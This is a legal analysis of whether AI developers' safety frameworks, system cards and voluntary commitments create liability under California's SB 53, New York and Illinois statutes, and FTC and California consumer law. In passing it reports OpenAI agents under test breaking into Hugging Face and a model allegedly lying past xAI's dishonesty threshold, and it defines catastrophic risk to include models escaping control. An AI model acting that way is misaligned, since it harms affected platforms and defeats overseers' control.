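# Whether Gaps Between AI Developers' Safety Claims and Their Conduct Are Legally Actionable

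## What AI developers promised and what makes a broken promise actionable

Companies that build the most capable AI models make safety claims in policies on how they will handle dangerous models, reports on the tests they ran, pledges to governments, and executives' blog posts and interviews. Critics accuse several of these companies of not doing what they said. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out allegations against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, drawn from the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to corporate AI safety policies. OpenAI, Google and xAI have replied that they met the rule in question or that it did not apply. Anthropic changed its rule openly and gave reasons.

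A statement is actionable if someone has the right to sue over it and the alleged facts, if true, would meet every element of a legal claim. Breaking a promise is not in itself illegal in the United States. Contract law covers promises that someone gave something in return for, and laws against deception cover statements that were false or misleading when made. AI developers made most of their safety statements to the general public rather than to a contracting party, so laws against deception are usually more relevant than contract law.

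### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve.

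A framework works as an if-then rule. The developer sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It then tests whether any of its models have reached the threshold. If one has, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, while still building it. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in only nine each, and conditions for halting development in eight.

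OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the three steps. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity and slowed the release. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was the first model it had placed at Critical. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity, and limiting the strongest cyber features to a small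 group of testers.

Safeguards cost money, which gives a developer a commercial reason to conclude that its model falls short of the threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under it.

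How much that pressure can affect a decision depends on how the threshold is drafted. Most thresholds are verbal, so someone at the company has to decide whether a set of test scores amounts to, say, "meaningful" help for a novice. Gallagher reports that one of xAI's thresholds is instead numerical and bars the company from putting a model into use if it lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the score can check whether a model crossed that threshold. A plaintiff who wants to prove that a model crossed a verbal threshold will usually need the company's internal evidence, and even then will be arguing over a matter of judgment.

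A system card, also called a model card, is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) put Anthropic's joint card for an Opus and a Sonnet model at 122 pages, with about ten on safety evaluations and 36 on the gravest risks. A card can cover less than a reader would assume. GPT-5, for example, combined a faster model, a reasoning model, smaller fallbacks and a router that chose among them, and *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that OpenAI's card focused its evaluations on particular models within that bundle. OpenAI disclosed this limit, but a card that omitted it could mislead readers even if every statement in it were true.

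### The White House and Seoul commitments

Alongside their own policies, the developers signed two sets of voluntary commitments: safety promises made without legal compulsion.

The first came on July 21, 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The sixth commitment matters most here. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations conducted, significant performance limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The companies committed to report on dangerous capabilities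 only to the extent that disclosure would be responsible.

The reporting commitment is loosely worded. It sets no deadline, so a report published a month after the model is not obviously a breach. It covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship model is covered. If it means the day of release, a company can argue that its new model merely matched a rival's and therefore required no report. The second reading is not absurd, but the first seems more natural because the commitment names specific models.

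The text describes the commitments as "voluntary", not as legally binding, and the administration called them a first step toward binding obligations. PBS noted at the time that they gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so a developer could now argue that state law has ended the reporting promise. A critic could answer that a state statute on catastrophic risk does not cover substantially the same issues as commitments that include watermarking, bias and privacy.

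The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signers: the seven from the White House plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies' central promise was to show how they met the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain what they would do if they reached them and, "in the extreme", would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below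 the threshold. They also promised to adhere to all this, and reaffirmed the practice of reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The reporting clause matters for xAI because it had not signed the White House commitments in 2023.

These, too, are described as "voluntary commitments", and neither text names a court, a regulator or a penalty. The Seoul signers also kept the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve" provided the signers say so publicly and give reasons. So a company that weakens its framework and announces why has arguably kept this part of its commitment. Failing to publish any framework is harder to defend, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that have not published one, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

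### Why a broken promise is not automatically a false statement

In July 2026, an expert panel concluded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* that company leaders' messages had drifted so far from conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That finding may well be right, but it would not establish the element of falsity, which requires that a statement was untrue, or left a misleading impression, when the speaker made it. The kind of statement determines what must be untrue.

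If a developer announces, "Before releasing this model, we tested whether it would help with biological weapons," it is making a statement of fact. The statement is false if nobody ran the test, and the company's later conduct cannot change that.

Suppose the company instead writes, "We do not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it." This describes its present policy, so it is false if no such rule existed when the company made the statement, or if staff routinely ignored the rule. One skipped test a year later is weaker evidence that the statement was false, because the policy may have been a sham all along or the company may have broken a real rule once.

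Suppose an AI developer promises to publish a safety report within thirty days of every release, then publishes one late. The developer has broken its promise, but the promise was a statement about the future and was neither true nor false when made. A promise also implies that the developer intends to keep it, and that implication can be false. If the developer never intended to keep the promise, it committed promissory fraud. It did not commit promissory fraud if it meant to publish on time but later ran short of staff or became unwilling to publish.

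The last kind is opinion, such as "We believe our safeguards are strong enough for this model." An opinion is false if the speaker did not hold it, and it can mislead if the speaker left out facts that undercut it, for example a memo in which the company's own testers said the safeguards were not strong enough. An opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong.

Real documents mix all four kinds of statement, often within a page, and the legal effect of a sentence depends largely on its verb. OpenAI states a present policy when it writes that, until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold." Meta makes a promise when it writes that "we will stop development" of a model that passes its critical threshold and whose risk it cannot mitigate. xAI commits itself to very little when it describes thresholds and procedures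 that it "may utilize". When OpenAI wrote that it "now" believed Astra met the Critical threshold, it gave an opinion, but the test results behind that opinion are matters of fact.

### The questions a claim must answer

Each law against deception has its own elements, but a claim over a safety statement has to get through roughly the same questions.

1. Who may sue? A state attorney general, a federal agency, a customer and an investor each have different laws to work with. A member of the public who is merely alarmed usually has none.
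2. What exactly did the company say? The plaintiff needs the words, the date, the speaker and the fine print. Anthropic's pause commitment came with an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out.
3. Was it false or misleading at the time? A half-truth can be enough: a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but misleads because of what it leaves out.
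4. Was it material, meaning would it matter to the decisions of the people the law protects? In October 2024 Anthropic (2023) disclosed on its policy page that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. That is a breach of the framework, and it is hard to picture a customer or investor who would have acted differently because of it. A skipped test for biological weapons would be another matter.
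5. What did the speaker know or reasonably believe? Fraud requires scienter, a guilty state of mind that consists of knowledge or recklessness. Other laws ask for less.
6. What harm followed, and to whom? This is awkward for safety promises, because a broken one may raise a risk for everybody and cost no identifiable person a dollar. Private plaintiffs generally have to show a loss of their own. Public enforcers often do not.
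7. What can a court order? Depending on the law, the remedy may be compensation, a refund, a civil penalty, or an order to stop or correct the statement.

### Why dates matter

Courts judge a statement by the law in force when the speaker made it. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that turn the safety framework from a voluntary document into a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes this shift in detail. California's statute, SB 53, also forbids certain false statements about catastrophic risk, but it took effect on January 1, 2026, so it does not apply to a pledge made in 2023. For older episodes, a plaintiff has only the general law on consumer deception, fraud and securities. How the new statutes would have applied to those episodes is a hypothetical question, but a useful one because developers still make the same kinds of statement.

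A plaintiff also has to show which document the company was bound by, or speaking from, on the date in question, because developers revise their policies and some now keep two at once. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that only models scoring "high" or below after safeguards could continue in development. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework instead allows work on a Critical model to continue if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements. Anthropic had already made a similar split.

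The main episodes, in order of date, are these:

- July 2023: OpenAI pledges 20% of the computing power it has secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI.
- March to July 2025: Google, OpenAI and xAI release Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, with safety reports that critics call late or missing.
- April 2025: OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework and moves persuasion risks out of it.
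- May 14, 2025: Anthropic narrows the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- August 2025: xAI publishes a full safety framework, six months after the Seoul deadline.
- August 2025: xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1, allegedly past its own threshold for dishonesty.
- February 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without safeguards its framework required.
- February 12, 2026: Google ships an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, allegedly without publishing new risk evaluations.
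- February 24, 2026: Anthropic replaces its Responsible Scaling Policy and drops the commitment to pause.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; California sues OpenAI in November.

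## State laws that forbid false statements about catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have each made it illegal for the biggest AI developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk. California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The other two states copied its bans on false statements almost word for word, so most of what follows about California's text also applies to theirs.

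### The two bans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements, both in section 22757.12(e) of the state's Business and Professions Code. The risk-statement ban bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or about how it manages that risk. It applies to every company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The compliance-statement ban bars a large frontier developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", which is the statute's name for a safety framework. It applies only if the company and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

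The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is narrower than it sounds because the term is defined narrowly. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

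A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers is therefore outside the ban, and so are most claims about bias, privacy or political persuasion. Some false claims about hacking may be outside it too. The definition of catastrophic risk covers expert help only with weapons, and cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer that lies about how well its safeguards stop human criminals from using the model as a hacking assistant has arguably said nothing about catastrophic risk in the statutory sense, even if such an attack could cost billions. The lie could still break the compliance-statement ban if the developer's framework covers hacking assistance and the developer claimed to have followed it.

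The bans are otherwise broad. They apply to any "statement", so a developer can violate them in a system card, a blog post, or an interview an executive gives on the company's behalf. The state does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm. A developer that exaggerates how dangerous its model is, perhaps to impress customers, has also made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

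### What "materially" and "misleading" mean

SB 53 does not define "materially". The word could describe how far a statement departs from the truth, or how much the departure would matter to the audience. A system card that reports twelve tests for biological risk when the developer ran eleven is close to the truth, but the error would matter a great deal if the missing test was the one most likely to show that the model had crossed a threshold. Courts applying other deception laws generally consider whether the error would matter to the audience, and that reading seems better here too, since the Legislature wanted disclosures that people could use.

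It is also unclear whose decisions count. Materiality depends on what would matter to a reasonable consumer under consumer law and to a reasonable investor under securities law, but SB 53 does not single out either group. The Legislature's findings call for mandatory reporting to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. An emergency-services official might care a lot about a failed containment test that no subscriber to a coding assistant would notice. A misstatement deep in the technical part of a system card can therefore be material if the test is what matters to such officials, but if the test is what matters to an ordinary member of the public, the developer can argue that hardly anyone reads that part. The findings favor counting officials, as does the Legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally, but a court could still disagree.

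"Misleading" covers half-truths, and the redaction rules help to separate these from legitimate secrets. A developer may redact the documents it must publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A redaction marked this way does not mislead readers as a silently deleted test result would. The developer must also keep the original for five years.

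### The good-faith exception

Neither ban applies to a statement "made in good faith and … reasonable under the circumstances", but the statement must meet both conditions. A safety lead might sincerely believe that a model cannot help build a biological weapon but never have opened the test results. If the developer publishes that assurance and it turns out to be false, the exception does not apply, because making the claim without checking the results was unreasonable. The exception also does not cover a reassuring claim by an executive who privately thinks it is false, even if the evidence on file would have satisfied a reasonable person.

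This makes the bans easier to break than the law of fraud, which requires scienter. Under SB 53, an honest but careless false statement is a violation, so the standard is closer to negligence. Because tests for dangerous capabilities are uncertain, the exception should still protect a developer that ran sensible tests, described them fairly and turned out to be wrong. It is less clear what benchmark a court would use to judge the developer's conduct. Rushed testing before a launch would not be reasonable merely because every company did it.

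SB 53 also does not specify who must prove the exception. Ordinarily, the party that relies on an exception to a statutory ban must prove that it applies, which would put the burden on the developer. The legislative history offers some support for either side bearing the burden. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's September 2025 hearing, first describes the amendment as "exempting" statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, which sounds like a defense for the developer to prove. It later states that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" such statements, so the state might have to prove dishonesty or unreasonableness.

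The Legislature explicitly assigned the burden of proof in the same act's whistleblower provisions. An employee must first show that protected activity contributed to the company's action against the employee. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The good-faith exception does not assign the burden. Who bears it could decide cases, because the company holds the drafts, test logs and messages that show what it believed. Poor records hurt the developer if it has the burden, but may help it if the state does.

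Suppose a developer hires two laboratories to test whether its new frontier model helps novices make a pathogen. One finds no meaningful help, and the other finds that the model helps a lot. The system card reports only that "an independent laboratory found no meaningful help for novices". That sentence is a half-truth about catastrophic risk because it omits the second result, which would matter to any official assessing that risk.

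Whether the exception applies then depends on why the company left out the second result. The company could plausibly defend the omission if the second laboratory had tested an early prototype by mistake, though a careful company would have mentioned the result. If someone cut the result because it looked bad, the omission was neither reasonable nor in good faith.

### Duties that do not depend on a false statement

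A developer can also violate SB 53 without misleading anyone. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The good-faith exception applies only to the subdivision on false statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework and released a model without a required safeguard has still broken the law.

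This is often the easier claim for an enforcer, since it means comparing a written rule with what the company did. The Midas Project made this kind of claim when it alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required.

Under SB 53, each company writes the framework it must follow, which weakens the duty to comply. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, internal use of models, and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). But it does not set particular standards for them, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. A framework under which the company "may" apply a safeguard is very hard to breach. The duty to comply thus gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, and the companies that make the most precise commitments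 face the most legal risk.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. The statute sets no standard for judging the justification. Because the 30 days start after the change, a developer could apparently adopt a weaker rule on Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday and publish the new rule weeks later. If it announced on Tuesday that the release "complied with our framework", readers would naturally think it meant the old version still on its website. The announcement might therefore violate the ban on false or misleading statements about compliance, even though the release complied with the framework then in force.

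Finally, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies this requirement.

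The White House commitments of 2023 had no deadline for safety reports, but under SB 53 a report that appears the day after release is late. Two definitions soften the rule:

- "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. It does not include sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation, so neither internal use nor outside safety testing requires a public report. Large frontier developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months.
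- SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". The framework must describe how the developer decides when a change is large enough to require a new report, so the company draws that line for itself, at least initially.

### Models below 10^26 operations

All of these rules depend on how much computing a developer used for training. SB 53 counts the integer or floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just short of the 10^26 threshold. Another round of the same size would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model would be a frontier model.

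In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. If so, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were not "frontier models" under SB 53, however capable they were.

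Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. A company qualifies if it "has trained, or initiated the training of" a single frontier model, and the definition has no time limit. Starting a training run that the company intends to take past 10^26 operations is enough. Kaplan wrote "most", which suggests that at least one model exceeded that threshold. But SB 53 can cover a company without covering all of its models.

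The first half of the risk-statement ban covers false statements about risk from a developer's "frontier models", so it does not cover a false statement about the biological risk from a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the frontier threshold. The other half covers false statements about "management of catastrophic risk". That phrase does not mention frontier models, but the definition of catastrophic risk does, so the same limit applies. Even a system card full of lies may therefore fall entirely outside the ban if it covers only one model below the threshold.

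General claims are harder to classify. "We test all our models for dangerous capabilities before release" describes how the company manages both frontier models and smaller ones. If the company skipped the tests only for a smaller model, the state could argue that the whole sentence was a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. The company would reply that the sentence was false only about a model that, by definition, cannot pose a catastrophic risk.

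The ban on false compliance statements probably goes further and covers some models trained with less than 10^26 operations. It concerns the developer's framework, and frameworks usually set thresholds by what a model can do, not by how much computing went into it. If a company's framework applies to such a model and the company falsely claims to have followed it for that model, the ban's wording covers the claim.

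A developer would have a serious argument that any rules for smaller models are voluntary extras, because the statute defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which again presupposes a frontier model. The argument is stronger for a company like OpenAI that keeps a separate document to meet its legal obligations. The state could respond that the definition depends on a document's contents, not its title. The same dispute would arise over the duty to comply with the framework. Transparency reports leave little room for dispute because SB 53 requires them only for frontier models.

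Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model was trained with enough computation for the statute to cover it. Developers do not have to disclose training computation in their transparency reports, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. A watchdog that relied on such an estimate could prepare a careful complaint about a model that the statute does not cover.

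The Legislature expected the threshold to become outdated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted that more efficient training might reduce the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to models and developers at the frontier. It must also aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. Because the department can only make recommendations, the threshold remains 10^26 operations until the Legislature amends the statute.

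SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to all frontier developers, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones. A startup that trains a frontier model but has $400 million in annual revenue doesn't count as large, so it can violate the ban without facing a fine under the act.

### How California narrowed its bill

SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it for a first offense and 30% for repeat offenses. For a model with $200 million in computing costs, the maximum penalty for a first offense would have been $20 million.

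The legislators behind SB 53 then cut the bill back further to address opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

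Two less conspicuous changes bear on Kaplan's disclosure. The amendments excluded foundation models below the computing threshold, which created the gap for highly capable models trained with less computing. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change the bill's coverage of developers by regulation, which would have been a quicker way to close that gap.

Business groups still thought the bill was too harsh. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models too. Anthropic supported the bill and told the committee that the requirements would formalize what Anthropic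 and many other frontier companies already did.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when it passed the legislature in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after reaching a deal with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

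The table compares the parts that differ most.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on false statements start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, on the most natural reading |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
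| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The two bans and the good-faith exception are practically identical, so all three states share the uncertainty about materiality and the burden of proof. A few differences in the surrounding text could still affect a case.

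California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. This wording gives New York a better argument against a framework of vague aspirations. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad authority to write rules under the act, so it might clarify some of the open terms without waiting for a lawsuit.

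Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while California and New York use "has trained". A company that once trained a model above 10^26 operations, but has since trained only models below that threshold, would remain a frontier developer in California but could argue that it no longer is one in Illinois. The argument may fail, since legislatures often use the present tense loosely.

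The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* expressly starts the framework and audit duties on January 1, 2028, but sets no start date for the bans on false statements. The bans therefore appear to begin when the act as a whole takes effect, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives as January 1, 2027. During 2027, a developer could violate the ban on false statements about complying with its framework, even though Illinois would not yet require it to have one.

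The Illinois audit may be the most useful addition for proving that a statement was false. The auditor must check compliance with the whole section that contains the framework duties and the bans on false statements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. After an auditor has told a company that it did not follow its framework, the company would struggle to show that a public claim to the contrary was reasonable.

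### What three violations would cost

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a frontier model without running the biological-weapons tests its framework requires, but states in its system card that it ran them. California could plausibly allege three violations: failing to comply with the framework, making a false statement about compliance, and publishing a transparency report that does not meet the statute's requirements. At the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the penalties would total $3 million.

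If investors value the developer at $500 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.0006% of its value, like a $3 fine for a household worth $500,000. Even for a company that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in yearly revenue, the fine is a little over two days' revenue.

Once their statutes apply, New York and Illinois could each seek up to $7 million on the same facts if the second and third violations count as "subsequent" ones. That would bring the maximum from all three states to $17 million, or 0.0034% of the developer's value. California's earlier $10 million ceiling would have allowed that state alone to seek up to $30 million.

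These amounts are maximums, and each statute ties the fine to the severity of the violation. The total could be higher, though, because SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a company repeats one false sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview, a court might find one violation or three. A fine of this size seems unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain far more from an early release. SB 53 also does not provide for an order to correct a false statement. The state would have to seek one under other law, which SB 53 allows because it preserves existing rights and remedies. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows that the state is willing to sue a major developer.

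### Federal preemption

Valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, and the Trump administration wants to use this rule against state AI laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the California and New York statutes may be prime targets. The administration's National Policy Framework for AI also calls for preempting state laws that regulate AI development.

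But an executive order does not repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pass a law that displaces the statute, or a court would have to find that the statute conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. After Illinois acted, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that it considered federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term. Latham & Watkins reported that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary federal review process for new frontier models.

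California and New York may let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard instead of their own rules on reporting safety incidents, but that would not excuse a false statement. Illinois's provision is broader. A developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this Act" to that extent. A developer could argue that this covers the bans on false statements, but the federal standard would first have to require independent audits comparable to those in Illinois.

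SB 53's provisions are severable, so if Congress or a court overrode part of the law, the rest could survive. A federal law that preempted state control over how companies develop AI might end the duty to follow a framework but leave the bans on false statements about it in force.

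## Consumer protection law on deceptive safety claims

Older consumer deception laws apply to every industry, and the broadest of them are stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because they do not excuse honest and reasonable mistakes. But they protect people as buyers and users of products, and it is not obvious that anyone chooses a chatbot because of its developer's policy on biological weapons.

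### The FTC's three-part test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it, and private citizens cannot sue under it. In its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a House committee, the FTC (1983) explained that it would find deception when three elements are present:

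1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct regarding a product.

None of these elements requires the FTC to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or even that anyone believed the claim. This fits the law's purpose, which is more to protect buyers than to punish liars. A customer who pays for a safeguard that does not exist loses the same money whether the seller lied or forgot to check. If a system card reports a test that nobody ran, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the author thought a colleague had run it. SB 53's good-faith exception might excuse the same mistake if the belief was reasonable.

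A factual claim also implies that the company has grounds for it. If a developer says its filters block 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, readers will assume that somebody measured this. If nobody did, the claim is deceptive even if the figure later turns out to be right.

The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable reader. A company is not liable for unreasonable misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could take a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one, and fine print may not correct a misleading headline. So a developer that promised in large type to pause dangerous work, and listed the exceptions in a footnote, could still be found to have misled ordinary customers. It would have a better defense if it wrote for specialists such as AI researchers,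 who do read footnotes, because the FTC judges claims directed at a particular group by what that group knows, as with drug advertisements for doctors.

Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives limited protection, because the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. A developer knows more about its own unreleased model than anyone else, so "we believe this model falls below our High threshold" may well count as a factual claim.

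A company's vague praise of its own safety work, such as "we take safety seriously", is generally not actionable, because ordinary consumers do not treat it as a factual claim. Lawyers call such praise puffery. The company loses protection from liability once it adds a claim specific enough to check.

### When the FTC presumes materiality

Materiality is probably the hardest element to prove for AI safety claims, but the FTC can sometimes presume it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also presumes materiality when the seller meant to convey an implied claim, or when the seller knew or should have known that a claim was false or that an ordinary consumer would need an omitted fact. Intent is relevant here as evidence that the company expected the point to influence customers. The FTC also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. The company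 can offer evidence to rebut a presumption.

The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material to consumers. Neither presumption fits the statement "We tested this model for biological risks before release" very well, although it seems to qualify for both. The FTC justifies the presumption for express claims by citing the Supreme Court's remark that a business would not advertise something unless it believed consumers were interested, but a technical report on a policy page is not obviously an advertisement. The FTC's leading example of a safety claim comes from a case against the tire maker Firestone, and a driver whose tire fails may crash. In contrast, if a chatbot could help a stranger make a pathogen, a subscriber faces much the same danger whether they use that chatbot or another.

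Without a presumption, the FTC needs other evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey, credible testimony, or proof that a product with the claimed feature costs more than a similar product without it.

Two of the policy statement's endnotes make materiality easier for the FTC to prove. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, so it would not have to show that preferring a cautious developer is rational. The affected conduct also does not have to be a purchase. A 1982 complaint against Volkswagen, for example, concerned inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter. Someone who believes that a developer has thoroughly tested its AI agent might give the agent access to their email and bank account. A false claim about the tests could be material to that decision, even if they would have subscribed anyway.

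### California's two laws

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and its False Advertising Law forbids businesses from making untrue or misleading statements to sell goods or services. Under both laws, the test is whether a statement, including a half-truth, is likely to deceive members of the public, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002).

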